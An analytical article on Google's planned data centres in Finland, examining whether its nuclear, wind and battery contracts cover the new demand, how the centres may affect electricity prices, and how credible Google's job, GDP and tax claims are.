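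Google reports that it ran on 98% carbon-free electricity in Finland in 2023, with more than three quarters of that coming from its own contracts. Pervilä and Kangasharju note that the data behind the 98% come from third parties and that Google says nobody has checked them. They also warn against confusing energy over a year with power at a given moment. A company can buy as much wind power in a year as its servers use and still depend on other power plants when the grid is under most strain.

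### What the battery can do

The battery near Kajaani will deliver up to 94 MW, but how long it can sustain that output is still undisclosed. Most storage systems run for about four hours, according to *Google is building a bevy of renewable energy in Minnesota* (Blum, 2026). The wind company Neoen's battery in Finland stores 30 MWh and delivers 30 MW, so it can run for one hour at full power. Google plans a system in Minnesota that can run for 100 hours.

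The table shows the effect of each of these durations in a week without wind. Google's wind farms generate about 33,600 MWh in an average week.

| Duration at 94 MW | Energy stored | Share of the week's missing wind power | Time it could supply 780 MW of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94 MWh | 0.3% | 7 minutes |
| 4 hours | 376 MWh | 1.1% | 29 minutes |
| 100 hours | 9,400 MWh | 28% | 12 hours |

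Google would surely have advertised a 100-hour battery, so one of the first two rows is much more likely.

Google expects the battery to help balance the grid and stabilise prices "during even cold, windless periods". The battery can do this within each day, because demand falls at night and peaks in the morning and early evening. Fortum can charge it at 3 am and discharge it at 6 pm, when it may replace the most expensive power on the market, and can repeat this every day of a windless week. The battery can also respond almost instantly if a power plant fails.

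But power plants have to generate the electricity that charges the battery, and some of it is lost in charging and discharging, so over the whole week the battery slightly increases Finland's electricity demand. Its 94 MW is also only about 0.6% of the country's peak demand, which Pervilä and Kangasharju put at about 15,000 MW.

### Cutting demand at the data centres

Google has tried demand response in Finland. Mehra and Hasegawa (2023) explain the method in *Supporting power grids with demand response at Google data centers*. A grid operator warns Google that power will be short in a particular place. Staff pass the time and location to the system that plans Google's computing worldwide. An algorithm then sets hourly limits on non-urgent work in the affected data centres, such as processing uploaded YouTube videos or adding words to Google Translate. The work waits until the shortage is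 over or moves to a data centre on another grid. Searches, maps and other services that people are waiting for carry on as usual.

Between December 2022 and March 2023, when Europe was short of natural gas, Google scheduled daily power reductions from 5 pm to 9 pm at Hamina and in four other European countries. Mehra and Hasegawa did not say how many megawatts Google saved, so their account shows that the software works but not how large a reduction a grid operator could count on.

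Cutting power use for four hours in the evening is also much easier than cutting it for several days. Video processing can wait until midnight, but after a few days the backlog grows and the spare servers run out. Moving work abroad would help for longer, unless the other country has the same cold, still weather. Training an AI model is in principle easy to pause, but answering users' questions is not. Argus' *Nordic data centres to support power demand growth* (2026) describes cloud and AI centres in general as a large, steady load that does not respond to prices.

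Operators may not want to cut demand even when they can. In May 2026, an unnamed company with very large data centres was asked whether it could use less power when the grid was struggling. Manner quotes its reply: "We don't have the incentive to do that". Pervilä and Kangasharju attribute this to power contracts. A company that has fixed its price for years ahead does not pay more when prices rise for other buyers.

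This argument applies only partly to Google's contracts. When there is no wind, a pay-as-produced wind contract delivers nothing, so Google has to buy that share of its electricity elsewhere, probably at the market price. If the Loviisa contract gives it a fixed quantity, Google could use less and sell the difference. The main obstacle to pausing the data centres is probably the cost of idle servers. If Google spends €7.8 billion on servers for 780 MW of data centres and replaces them after five years, each megawatt-hour of lost computing wastes about €230 of equipment. Pausing would make financial sense only if electricity cost well over €230 per megawatt-hour, because Google also expects to earn a profit on the servers.

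### Google's balance over a year

Google's contracts should supply about 5.9 TWh a year from 2030, with 4.2 TWh from Loviisa and 1.75 TWh from wind. This equals a steady draw of about 675 MW.

Demand is harder to estimate because Google has not said how much electricity its data centres will use. Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026) reports that VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research centre, forecast in October that the country's data centres would use 13–23 TWh in 2030. Helsinki Times' *Data centres set to consume nearly a fifth of Finland's electricity* (2026) gives their forecast capacity as 1,953–3,368 MW. Those figures imply an average draw of about 77% of capacity. At that rate, the 780 MW of capacity estimated from Google's budget would draw about 600 MW, and Hamina's existing servers would bring the total to 680 MW.

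| Google's average draw in Finland | Use per year | Compared with 5.9 TWh under contract |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW (first buildings only) | 2.6 TWh | 3.3 TWh left over |
| 500 MW | 4.4 TWh | 1.5 TWh left over |
| 680 MW (central estimate) | 6.0 TWh | About even |
| 900 MW | 7.9 TWh | 2.0 TWh short |
| 2,000 MW (roughly everything in the EIA programmes) | 17.5 TWh | 11.6 TWh short |

The match at 680 MW may mean that Google sized the Loviisa contract to its building plans, but the capacity estimate is so rough that it could also be a coincidence. Google can plausibly say that its contracts will cover the first phase's electricity use over a year. They would cover only about a third of the use if Google builds everything it might eventually build in the north.

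### The same balance on a cold, still day

Finland's whole wind fleet can stop at once. In the lowest hour in Manner's data for 2026, output was minus 14 MW, because idle turbines still use a little electricity. Google's wind farms would supply nothing in such an hour, leaving its half of the Loviisa nuclear plant's output. That half is 531 MW with both reactors running and all the planned upgrades finished. With one reactor stopped, Google would get half as much if its contract is for a share of whatever the plant generates.

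| Google's average draw | Both reactors running | One reactor stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 230 MW left over | 30 MW short |
| 500 MW | 30 MW left over | 230 MW short |
| 680 MW | 150 MW short | 410 MW short |
| 900 MW | 370 MW short | 630 MW short |
| 2,000 MW | 1,470 MW short | 1,730 MW short |

Demand response could close the smaller gaps. Fingrid has proposed a 30% cut in electricity use for emergencies. If Google made that cut, a load of 680 MW would fall to about 480 MW, and Loviisa could supply all of it. The battery could supply up to 94 MW for a few hours.

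The day looks worse for Finland as a whole than these figures suggest, because Loviisa already supplies other users. When Google starts taking half of the output, the people and factories that now use it will need electricity from elsewhere. At the central estimate, Google adds 600 MW to national demand, about 4% of the peak, while the planned upgrades at Loviisa add 48 MW of supply. The remaining 550 MW or so has to come from other Finnish plants, imports, or users who agree to consume less. The gap would be smaller only if Loviisa would otherwise have closed, which the evidence on the nuclear contract makes unlikely, at least in the early 2030s.

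Finland has limited capacity to meet additional electricity demand. It already relies on Sweden to cover its shortfall, and Manner reports that the connections between the countries are fully used and that a new one takes six or seven years. Sweden may also have less to spare. Its grid operator, Svenska kraftnät, expects the Nordic region's annual surplus to fall from about 53 TWh in 2026 to 29 TWh by 2030, according to Argus. Pervilä and Kangasharju write that companies are planning projects that would use a lot of electricity in northern Sweden, the source of much of Finland's imported electricity. In a report for Fingrid, the consultancy AFRY (2023) concluded that Finland had a growing need for capacity that is both reliable and flexible.

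### Forecasts for the whole country

Google is one of many companies planning data centres in Finland, and forecasts of their total consumption have risen quickly.

Metsähallitus' *Roadmap for Finnish data centres*, which summarises the government's national plan, puts Finnish data centres' electricity use at 1.6 TWh in 2024 and 5–6 TWh in 2030. Argus reported in March 2026 that the Norwegian grid operator Statnett expected about 4 TWh by 2030. VTT's forecast in October was two to six times as high. *Datakeskukset tuovat talotekniikkaan kaivattua kasvua* (Laine, 2026) reports that Antti Poikola, executive director of the Finnish Data Center Association, gave a similar figure that month, up to 2,800 MW by 2030, and that builders are working on at least 23 large data centre projects.

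| Forecast | Starting level | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Statnett, in Argus | About 2 TWh (2024) | About 4 TWh |
| National roadmap, in Metsähallitus | 1.6 TWh (2024) | 5–6 TWh |
| Ramboll, in Pervilä and Kangasharju | 285 MW (2025) | 1,700 MW |
| Poikola, in Laine | 368 MW (2026) | Up to 2,800 MW |
| VTT, in Helsinki Times and Demokraatti | About 450 MW (2026) | 1,953–3,368 MW; 13–23 TWh |

The starting levels differ partly because of their dates, and partly because some count installed capacity and others actual use.

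VTT's range applies if every known project with a building permit goes ahead. Read strictly, this excludes Google's northern sites, which could hardly have had permits for data centres while their environmental assessments were unfinished. The Finnish Data Center Association, an industry body, published the study, and the industry has reasons to present itself as large and growing. But a forecast that data centres will use up to 19% of Finland's electricity, compared with 2–3% now, is not obviously good publicity.

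The 12–19% share also depends on how much electricity other consumers use. VTT's figures imply total consumption of about 108–121 TWh in 2030, up from 85 TWh in 2025, so they include substantial growth in industry, heating and transport. Without that growth, the same data centre consumption would make up about 14–22% of the total.

The planned projects on Manner's June list total 7,777 MW, but this is not a forecast of how much will be built. Of this, 2,446 MW was already decided or due to start by the end of 2027, companies were planning 3,310 MW for the end of 2029, and 2,020 MW had only reached a feasibility study. Manner concluded that data centres could raise Finland's electricity consumption, which averages about 10,000 MW, by 20–50% before the end of the decade.

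The 2,446 MW figure is the most useful of these. Adding the 285 MW already in use gives about 2,700 MW, which is close to Poikola's figure and within VTT's range. The three estimates are probably based on many of the same project announcements, so they are not fully independent.

Pervilä and Kangasharju think that adding up the applications gives badly inflated totals, which they expect Finland will not reach for decades, if ever. Developers apply for the highest capacity they might ever need, to avoid repeating the process later. Data centres then fill up gradually. Hamina, for example, took more than 13 years to reach 80 MW.

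They are right about the applications, but Hamina's history is a poor basis for predicting future growth. Google took about 15 years to invest its first €3.5 billion there, and now plans to spend nearly four times as much on its four Finnish sites in two years. AI chips also lose value quickly, so companies buy them to use immediately. The low end of VTT's range, around 2,000 MW, looks reachable by 2030 or soon after. The high end would require nearly everything to go well, and one of Finland's largest developers has already had to stop work at two sites.

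### How new demand changes the price

Most electricity in the Nordic countries is sold in an auction held the day before delivery. Producers offer electricity at the lowest price they will accept, and the auction takes the cheapest offers first until there is enough to meet demand. The last offer it accepts sets the price for everyone.

An extra 600 MW of demand can therefore raise the price slightly or a great deal. On a mild, windy day, plenty of cheap offers are left, and the price might rise from €20 to €21 per megawatt-hour. On a cold, still evening, the cheap plants are all running, and the next 600 MW might come from an old reserve plant or from a factory that will shut down if the price is high enough. The price could jump from €200 to €400. These figures are illustrative, but in Manner's data for January 2025 to July 2026, Finnish prices range from slightly below zero to more than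 80 cents per kilowatt-hour, or €800 per megawatt-hour.

AFRY modelled how data centres would affect electricity prices for the government's data centre roadmap. It assumed that they would draw 2,500 MW in 2030, about eight times as much as they did at the time. It found that the average annual price would be about 10% higher, even if electricity production grew at a similar pace, according to Energy Market Price's *The swift growth of data centers in Finland* (2025), which relays a report by Yle. Data centre demand would push the price above 50 cents per kilowatt-hour for about 100 hours a year, with peaks of up to 90 cents in about 30 of those hours.

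A hundred hours at €500 per megawatt-hour contribute €5.70 to the annual average price. Ten per cent of the 2024 average is €4.60, so the most expensive 1% of hours could account for most of the increase AFRY found. New wind farms do not remove the increase because they lower prices when it is windy, and most of the expensive hours occur when there is little wind.

An increase of €4.60 per megawatt-hour would add about €23 a year to the bill of a household that uses 5 MWh, and about €92 for a house with electric heating that uses 20 MWh. The increase for the electrically heated house would probably be larger, because it uses the most electricity during the cold weather that makes prices jump. Customers with fixed-price contracts would notice the change only when they renewed.

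Google's 600 MW of new demand is about 27% of the increase in AFRY's scenario. If the price effect were proportional, Google would add about €1.25 per megawatt-hour, or €6 a year for the smaller household. Kallio (2026), in *Googlen datakeskukset kuluttavat yllättävän vähän sähköä, kertoo Kalevan teettämä laskelma*, similarly concluded from a calculation Kaleva had commissioned that Google's programme will raise everyone's price, but probably by too little for an ordinary customer to notice on the bill. However, Kallio's estimate of Google's consumption looks low. He wrote that the new data centres might use half as much electricity as the Tornio steelworks. If the steelworks uses 3–4 TWh a year, that is an average of only 170–230 MW.

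At 2025 consumption, an extra €1.25 per megawatt-hour costs Finnish electricity buyers more than €100 million a year in total, about four times the €26 million in network costs that Baringa credits to a northern location. Much of this money is a transfer to Finnish power producers and their owners, including the state and the cities, so it is not all a loss to the country.

AFRY's *Report on impacts of data centers on Finnish electricity market* also calculates that if data centres could shift 20% of their 2,500 MW through demand response, the average price would fall by more than €1 per megawatt-hour in a normal year and electricity users would save €125 million. The benefit would be greater in a dry year, when Nordic hydropower plants produce less.

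If the data centres made those cuts in 100 hours of the year, they would use 50,000 MWh less electricity, and other users would save €2,500 for each megawatt-hour cut. That is more than ten times the €230 of server time the operator would waste per megawatt-hour. But the operator would receive only a small part of the saving, and other electricity buyers would get the rest. Data centres will therefore cut their demand less than would be good for consumers, unless someone pays or requires them to cut more.

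### The case that supply will be enough

On the day of the announcement, Orpo and Porat both assured Finns that they would have enough electricity. Frances and Vens made a more detailed claim for Google, writing that the company was adding carbon-free supply to the grid so that its new demand "does not contribute to higher power prices for Finnish households". They said expert modelling had informed the choice of projects.

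The projects Google has contracted do not support a claim that strong. The wind farms have been affecting prices since 2025, so they cannot offset demand that starts in 2028 or later. The Loviisa plant offsets that demand only if it would otherwise have closed. The remaining contributions are the battery and 10 MW of extra capacity at Loviisa. Sari Multala, the climate and environment minister, argued in Google's press release that long-term deals like the one with Fortum encourage companies to build new power plants. This may prove true of the memorandum with Fortum, but very little of the capacity in the signed contract is new.

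Renewables Finland, the trade association for wind and solar companies, makes a better argument in *There is already a solution to data centre electricity demand* (2026). It counts more than 7.2 GW of onshore wind and solar projects that have permits and are ready to build, which could produce more than 15 TWh a year. Over 64 GW of other projects are in zoning or permitting. The developers lack customers, and AFRY agrees that stagnant demand discourages investment in new plants. AFRY also considers it unreasonable to control prices by restricting demand when Finland's economy is barely growing.

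The association published this in June, before VTT's forecast, and assumed data centres would need the output of about 2.2 GW of wind turbines in 2030, or roughly 6 TWh. VTT's forecast implies 11–21 TWh more than data centres use now, so the permitted projects would cover the low end but not the high end. At Alajoki-Peuralinna's yield, supplying all of it would take 4–7.5 GW of new wind power. Finland built more than 2.2 GW in 2022. At that pace, the work would take two to three and a half years, so it is possible by 2030 if developers start soon.

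Part of the 7.2 GW is solar. In August 2025, 66 solar projects with a combined peak capacity of 3,500 MW had permits or were under construction, according to the energy industry's association (Energiateollisuus, 2025). If Renewables Finland's count includes most of them, nearly half of the 7.2 GW would produce almost nothing in January.

Developers will also build only if they get a good enough price and the rules allow it. Fingrid (2025) says much of its forecast growth in consumption depends on cheap onshore wind, and notes that Finland published a draft law in 2025 on how far turbines must be from homes. Renewables Finland similarly makes its own claim conditional on the authorities not hindering permits and construction unnecessarily.

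Its other argument is that keeping data centres out of Finland would not keep prices down. Companies would build them elsewhere in the Nordic region, perhaps in Sweden, and the effect on prices would be much the same because the two countries share a market. This is true in most hours, but not when the connections between them are full. Finland then has to meet its own demand, and its price diverges from Sweden's. These hours account for most of the price increase in AFRY's model.

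### The case for concern

Manner is worried about timing because data centres can add thousands of megawatts of demand in a few years. He asks how quickly production can grow, what will cover the days with little wind, and where Finland has gas-fired plants it can turn up when needed. He draws no conclusion from the figures, but they suggest a shortage of reliable power rather than of total energy over the year.

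After Google's announcement, opposition politicians warned that the deal could strain Finland's power supply, Lehto reported. Finance Minister Riikka Purra told parliament in 2025 that large data centre projects could drive up electricity prices, while Orpo insisted that Finland needed them, according to Energy Market Price. In its release on the data centre roadmap, published by Baltic News as *Finland sets out measures to attract data centres with high value added*, the government also conceded that rapid growth could raise prices for all users.

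High prices are a more likely result than blackouts. Fingrid can refuse or delay connections if it does not expect to have enough power, and very high prices make some factories and households use less before the grid runs short. Even when there is enough electricity, a family with electric heating can pay several times the usual price for a week.

In a study from LUT University (2026), Professor Samuli Honkapuro proposes a stricter test for new data centres. He would apply the EU's rules for renewable hydrogen to them, so that they do not put extra strain on the power system. Under those rules, a hydrogen plant generally has to buy electricity from renewable plants that started operating no more than three years before it did. The Loviisa nuclear plant would not qualify. Google's two newest wind farms would qualify for a data centre that opened by spring 2028, but not for the first building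 at Vaala, which is due in 2029.

### What would settle the argument

The most useful missing figure is Google's electricity demand in Finland for each year. If demand averages less than about 530 MW, Loviisa can cover it even on a windless day, provided both reactors are running. If it averages more than about 675 MW, Google's current contracts would also fall short over the year as a whole. Google has begun to disclose figures to the licensing authority, so this may be the first open question to be answered.

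The credibility of Google's offer of demand response will depend on its grid connection terms. A promise to explore it is of little use to Fingrid, but a binding commitment to cut a stated number of megawatts at short notice, for a stated number of hours, would remove much of the risk on cold days. The battery's capacity in megawatt-hours would also be useful to know.

Google could publish the modelling behind its claim about households. Convincing modelling would compare Finnish prices with and without the new data centres in a cold, windless and dry winter, and would include a separate result assuming Loviisa stays open anyway. If prices were the same with and without the data centres, Google would be right, and AFRY's 10% would have to come from other companies' data centres.

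Renewables Finland's case depends on developers starting to build several gigawatts of the permitted wind projects in 2027 and 2028, so that the electricity arrives by 2030. If the projects still lack customers at the end of 2027 while data centres are being built, Manner's concern about timing will look justified.

After the new servers start, their effect will be easier to see in the price gap between Finland and northern Sweden than in average prices, which rainfall, wind and temperature move far more than Google can. The gap in cold hours with little wind can be compared with the gap in similar hours of earlier winters. If it widens as data centres fill up, that would mean Finland is running short of reliable domestic power.

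## Jobs and economic output

Google expects the programme to add an average of €3.6 billion a year to Finland's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2027 and 2028, and to support more than 37,000 jobs nationwide. About 16,000 of those jobs would be in construction, with a combined labour income averaging €911 million a year. Once the sites are running, Google expects them to support 7,000 jobs a year, with average pay 24% above the Finnish median.

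Some news reports changed these claims. ITPro left out the word "annual", which halved the GDP figure of €7.2 billion over the two years. Demokraatti's *VM:ltä arvio Googlen miljardeista* (2026) described the 37,000 jobs as new, but Google wrote only "support". The number of jobs supported is a modelled count that includes jobs at suppliers and at the shops and services where workers spend their pay. Many of the people counted would have had a job anyway.

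### Who produced the figures

Google has not said who produced its estimates of jobs and economic output, or how. It named no consultant or method in its English press release or in the Finnish version issued the same day (Google, 2026). For Ireland, by contrast, it named its consultant, Implement Economics, and published a methodology annex. For the 2024 expansion at Hamina, it cited the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated about 1,900 direct, 1,650 indirect and 640 induced construction jobs a year for two years, according to Business Finland.

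The new figures appear to come from a model similar to Deloitte's. Deloitte's total was 2.2 times its number of direct jobs, and the new figure of 37,000 is 2.3 times the 16,000 jobs in construction.

Google also left it unclear whether the 37,000 is a yearly average or a total for both years. The pay figure suggests a yearly average. Dividing €911 million by 16,000 gives about €57,000 per job, which is plausible for a full-time construction worker if it includes the employer's contributions. If the 16,000 were spread over two years, each job would pay €114,000 a year, which is too high to be plausible. Google is therefore claiming about 74,000 years of work over the two years.

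### How an input–output model works

Consultants usually calculate such figures with an input–output model. Copenhagen Economics used one to study data centres in Portugal, according to Startups Magazine. The model uses official tables of what each industry buys from the others. It traces a company's spending through those purchases and adds up the wages and profits earned along the way, which together make up most of GDP.

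Suppose Google pays a Finnish builder €100 million for a server hall. The builder keeps €40 million as wages and profit, buys €40 million of goods and services from Finnish suppliers, and spends the remaining €20 million on imports. Each supplier keeps half of what it receives, spends a quarter with other Finnish companies and spends the rest on imports. The workers and owners then spend €30 million of their income in Finnish shops and restaurants, which divide their revenue in the same proportions as the suppliers.

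| Effect | Who earns the money | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The builder | €40 million |
| Indirect | Suppliers, and their suppliers | €27 million |
| Induced | Shops and services where people spend their pay | €20 million |
| Total | | €87 million |

The model turns these sums into jobs by using the average number of workers each industry needs per million euros of sales.

Some studies report "total output" instead of GDP. An assessment by the engineering consultancy Ramboll for a Finnish municipality defines total output as turnover, the value of everything companies sell. In the example, turnover is about €193 million, more than twice the gain in GDP, because the same steel beam counts when the steel company sells it and again as part of the price of the hall.

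### What the model leaves out

Imported equipment adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. If the €100 million hall also holds €150 million of imported servers, the project costs €250 million but adds only €87 million to GDP, or 35% of its cost. A careful model accounts for this, but outsiders cannot check whether Google's model does without seeing its method.

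The model also assumes that the workers would otherwise have been idle. In a boom, a builder who goes to Muhos leaves another site short of staff, and the country gains little. The assumption is more reasonable than usual at present. Erno Mähönen of the economy ministry told STT that construction unemployment was high enough that any building investment would visibly raise employment. Kimmo Palonen, who chairs the Construction Union, wrote in Rakentaja-lehti's *Datakeskukset, uhka vai mahdollisuus?* (2026) that without data centres the industry would stay miserable for a long time. But Palonen said that infrastructure builders were already doing much better than housebuilders. Data centres also need many electricians and cooling engineers, whose work an unemployed bricklayer cannot easily do.

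Some of the workers may come from abroad and take most of their pay back with them. YIT's *Data centers bring investments and work to Finland* disputes this, saying Finns do most of the construction, installation and project management. YIT is the leading builder of Finnish data centres and wants more contracts, but it also has a decade of experience with the people who work on these projects.

Google's total also excludes any jobs lost because of its effect on other electricity users. The price rise estimated earlier for Google's new demand would cost Finnish buyers more than €100 million a year, which could lead a factory to cut production, and a hydrogen company might be unable to get a grid connection.

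### Testing the GDP claim

Google's €7.2 billion figure is 55% of the €13 billion it plans to spend. The Finance Ministry expects 20–30% of the spending, or €2.6–3.9 billion over the two years, to reach Finnish producers, plus some multiplier effects. Janne Huovari of the ministry said the effect on GDP would probably be less than 1%, compared with the 1.2% a year implied by Google's figure.

The claim is hard to reconcile with a budget made up mostly of servers. If servers take 60% of the budget, €5.2 billion is left for everything else, and each of those euros would have to add €1.38 to GDP. In the worked example, a euro spent with a Finnish builder adds €0.87. A model with generous assumptions about household spending could give a figure above €1, but €1.38 is high for a small country that imports much of what it buys. If the €13 billion included no servers, €0.55 per euro would be enough,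 but the budget would then pay for far more than the 500–900 MW of data centres estimated earlier.

Economic forecasters have raised their growth forecasts by less than Google's figure would suggest. An extra €3.6 billion in 2027 would raise that year's growth by about 1.2 percentage points. A week before the announcement, Danske Bank expected growth of 1.4% in 2027, according to Demokraatti's *Danske* (2026). It then raised its forecast to 2.1%, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Lenta.ru's *Экономике Финляндии предрекли рост благодаря миллиардам от Google* (2026). The research institute Labore raised its forecast from 1.2% to 1.6%, and its larger rival Etla now expects 1.9%, according to Demokraatti's *Etla ja Labore korjaavat talousennusteitaan* (2026). The European Commission raised its forecast only from 1.4% to 1.6% between spring and November, according to Demokraatti's *Nyt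 jysähti* (2026).

Other news also affected these forecasts, so the revisions do not measure Google's effect exactly. Danske's revision is the largest and came closest to the announcement. Its 0.7 percentage points would be worth about €2.1 billion, which fits Huovari's view better than Google's.

The Bank of Finland's *Forecast tables 2025–2028 (June 2026)* (2026) puts GDP growth at 1.2% in 2027, so Google's programme could account for a large part of the country's growth that year. But most of the gain in GDP will disappear when construction ends unless other projects take over.

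### Jobs during construction

The 37,000 can be checked against two other studies. According to Demokraatti, VTT estimated in its October study that planned data centres would bring €16.5–32 billion of construction investment, excluding servers, and 34,000–66,000 person-years of work in 2027–2030. That is about 2,060 person-years per €1 billion of this investment.

The other study is by Ramboll, for the Finnish Data Center Association (FDCA) and the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK), which summarise it in *Datakeskustoimialan potentiaali Suomessa* (2025). The study puts the effect of €12 billion of investment at 44,000 person-years, also excluding servers, or about 3,700 per €1 billion. Deloitte's figures for the €1 billion Hamina expansion come to almost 8,400 person-years.

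The table applies each rate to Google's programme and spreads the work over two years.

| Source of the rate | Jobs a year if servers take 60% of the €13 billion | Jobs a year if servers take none of it |
|---|---|---|
| VTT, in Demokraatti | 5,400 | 13,400 |
| Ramboll, in FDCA and EK | 9,500 | 23,800 |
| Deloitte, in Business Finland | 21,800 | 54,500 |

Google's figure is well above everything in the middle column. Only Deloitte's rate would produce it, and only if about €8.8 billion of the €13 billion is spent on things other than servers. VTT's rate is the lowest, perhaps because it leaves out some of the knock-on jobs in shops and services. Two studies paid for by the industry's association therefore give much lower results than Google's.

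About 10,000–20,000 jobs a year looks more likely than 37,000. The Finance Ministry's estimate implies a similar range, since €1.3–1.95 billion a year would support 13,000–20,000 jobs at Google's own ratio of about €97,000 of GDP per job. The lower figure would still be very welcome. Etla expects Finnish unemployment to reach a record before it starts to fall, and the OECD has said that growth in capital-intensive industries will improve the labour market only gradually, according to Demokraatti's *OECD* (2026).

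### Lasting jobs and Hamina's record

Google has not said how many of the 7,000 lasting jobs will be at the data centres, which Mähönen said made the total hard to judge. Kaleva reported that Matti Roitto of the Industrial Union called Google's estimate of direct jobs over-optimistic because data centres do not usually employ many people. But Google has published no separate estimate of direct jobs, so Roitto may have mistaken the 7,000 figure for one.

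Google's Hamina site is a better guide to job numbers. According to ITPro, Google said in 2019 that the site "supports 4,300 jobs". Five years later, about 400 people worked there, including contractors such as caterers and security guards. By then Google had invested €3.5 billion, or nearly €9 million per worker. It expected the next €1 billion to add 100 full-time jobs, or €10 million per job.

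The newest count, also about 400, comes from The Asia Business Daily's *Ⅱ. Finland’s Eco-Friendly Data Center, a Partner in Urban Transformation*, whose reporter visited in July 2026, when Google was constructing its seventh building. The article may be repeating the 2024 count, since it also repeats Deloitte's figures from that year and mislabels one of them. If the count is right, the 100 extra jobs had not yet appeared, which is unsurprising because the expansion was unfinished.

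At €9–10 million per job, the €13 billion would create about 1,300–1,450 jobs on the four sites. VTT forecasts 3,500–6,000 permanent data centre jobs in 2030, or about 1.8 per megawatt, which would mean a similar 1,400 jobs for 780 MW. Hamina has 400 people for an average draw of about 80 MW, a ratio that would imply 3,900 jobs. But a campus that draws ten times as much power does not need ten times as many guards or technicians, so 1,400 is the better estimate.

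On that basis, about 5,600 of Google's 7,000 jobs would be off site, or four for every job on site. The Ramboll study uses a similar method and estimates 9,900 jobs in 2030 for 1.2 GW of data centres, which would be about 6,400 for 780 MW. Google's total is therefore normal by the industry's standards, but it depends heavily on the model's assumptions about suppliers and household spending.

Microsoft (2026) makes a more modest forecast for its own Finnish data centres, which it expects to support 12,650 local jobs during construction but only 725 in operation, also counting jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending. At the same ratio, Google's 74,000 person-years of construction work would be followed by about 4,200 lasting jobs, or 2,100 if Microsoft's construction figure is a yearly average.

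The investment works out to about €1.9 million for each of the 7,000 supported jobs, or about €9 million for each of the 1,400 site jobs. Finnish taxpayers are not funding it, so the high cost per job is not in itself wasteful. The cost per job matters when the state or a municipality gives up something to attract the investment, such as land, grid capacity or tax revenue.

At VTT's rate, the two buildings now planned at Muhos would need about 400–540 people, in a municipality of 8,800 residents. FDCA and EK say employment effects are especially significant outside the cities, in areas that have lost industry. But *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) reports little effect on rural economies in the United States. This is probably because rural areas have few companies able to supply a data centre, so the contracts go to the nearest city. Muhos is close enough to Oulu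 for staff to commute and for Oulu's companies to do much of the work. Vaala and Otanmäki are more remote, so more of the workers may live nearby, but recruiting them will be harder.

### Taxes and municipal revenue

Google's subsidiary Tuike Finland paid an average of about €20 million a year in corporate, payroll and property taxes from 2018 to 2023, according to FDCA and EK. If tax grew in line with investment, the €13 billion would bring in roughly another €75 million a year. This estimate is rough because corporate tax depends on profit, and Google can deduct the falling value of its servers from that profit. FDCA and EK note that the largest tax payments often come years after the investment.

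The Ramboll study gives a much larger figure of €400 million a year in tax from operating data centres by 2030. Scaled to 780 MW, that would be about €260 million. This estimate counts taxes across the whole supply chain, including value-added tax and the income tax of suppliers' employees. Like the job figures, it includes some people who would have worked and paid tax anyway. The separate dispute over the electricity tax also affects the balance for the state.

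Property tax is the most dependable income for the municipalities. It applies to land and buildings but not to servers, so it will probably not apply to most of the €13 billion. Municipalities set the rate, which is about 1% to 2% of taxable value for most business buildings. The taxable value is usually well below the construction cost. At a rate of 1%, a server building with a taxable value of €100 million would bring in €1 million a year. In Vaala, which has fewer than 3,000 residents, that would be more than €330 per person.

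Workers pay municipal income tax where they live. Someone earning €50,000 pays perhaps €3,000 a year, so it would take over 300 resident workers to match the revenue from that one building. A council therefore has good reason to want a data centre even if most of the staff commute from elsewhere.

It is unclear how much Hamina receives, because FDCA and EK do not separate property tax from the rest of the €20 million. A figure from the city would be the best available guide to what the northern councils can expect.

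### Suppliers, research and cloud services

Supporters of data centres argue that most of the benefit lies beyond the jobs on site. Google worked with more than 600 Finnish suppliers at Hamina between 2023 and 2025, including the network companies DNA, Elisa and Nokia. Jarkko Harjula of Cursor, the development company for the Kotka–Hamina region, told The Asia Business Daily that Google's name had raised the area's profile and that data centres, research institutions and schools were forming a cluster there. Several other data centre companies have set up within 100 km.

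The argument about suppliers is the strongest part of this reply. YIT is working on another data centre in Kajaani, and Finnish builders who gain experience on such projects can sell it abroad. But Google has not said how much it paid the 600 companies, and that total counts a supplier with one small order the same as Nokia. Sari Paljakka, a technical manager at the city of Hamina, hopes that data centres could eventually create up to 10,000 jobs. At Hamina's present ratio of investment to staff, creating that many jobs would take more than €100 billion of investment, so most of them would have to come from suppliers and other businesses.

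Building data centres does not automatically create research links. Teknologiateollisuus (2025), the technology industry association, wants Finland to tie data centre investments to research and development, for instance through a programme funded by Business Finland that brings together operators, technology companies and universities. Google has set aside €10 million of its community fund for research and innovation, which is less than 0.1% of the planned investment. It will also help train up to 100 students for data centre careers.

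Finnish companies get most of the value of cloud services regardless of where the servers are. A company in Tampere can use Gemini from a data centre in Belgium. Location matters for services that need very fast responses and for data that has to stay in Finland, and Google's Hamina data centre already provides for both. The new sites add capacity, which helps if computing is scarce, but Google will use it for customers across Europe.

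Google commissioned an earlier report, *Finland's economic opportunities from data centre investments*, to identify these wider effects and measure them where possible. The report was written in close cooperation with the Prime Minister's Office and the economy ministry, so the government has been familiar with the argument for years.

Much of the profit from the services will also go abroad, as both Huovari and the Industrial Union have pointed out. GDP includes profits that foreign owners earn in the country, but gross national income does not. Implement Economics reported that Google contributed €10.5 billion to Ireland's GDP in 2025 and nearly €8 billion to its national income. For Finland, Google has published only a GDP figure, and only for the construction years. An estimate of the data centres' contribution to national income once they are running would show much more clearly what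 Finns will gain from them.

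## Electricity tax, lobbying and proposed licensing

Google will pay a much higher rate of electricity tax at its new data centres than it did at Hamina for most of the years that site has operated. Finland ended its reduced rate for data centres at the end of June 2026. On 1 September the government cancelled the subsidy it had planned as a partial replacement, and Google announced its investment eight days later.

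### The two tax classes

Finland taxes electricity when it leaves the grid for a user. The grid company pays the tax to the state and usually adds it to the customer's transmission bill. The rate depends on what the electricity is used for, regardless of how it is generated, so Google's nuclear and wind contracts do not reduce its tax.

Households, shops, offices and most other services pay the class I electricity tax. The lower class II rate applies to manufacturing, greenhouses, and the large heat pumps and electric boilers that supply district heating. For April to December 2026, the Finnish Tax Administration's *Tax rates on electricity and certain fuels* gives 2.325 cents per kilowatt-hour for class I and 0.135 cents for class II. Both include a small fee for the country's emergency stockpiles. The difference is 2.19 cents per kilowatt-hour, or €21.90 per megawatt-hour.

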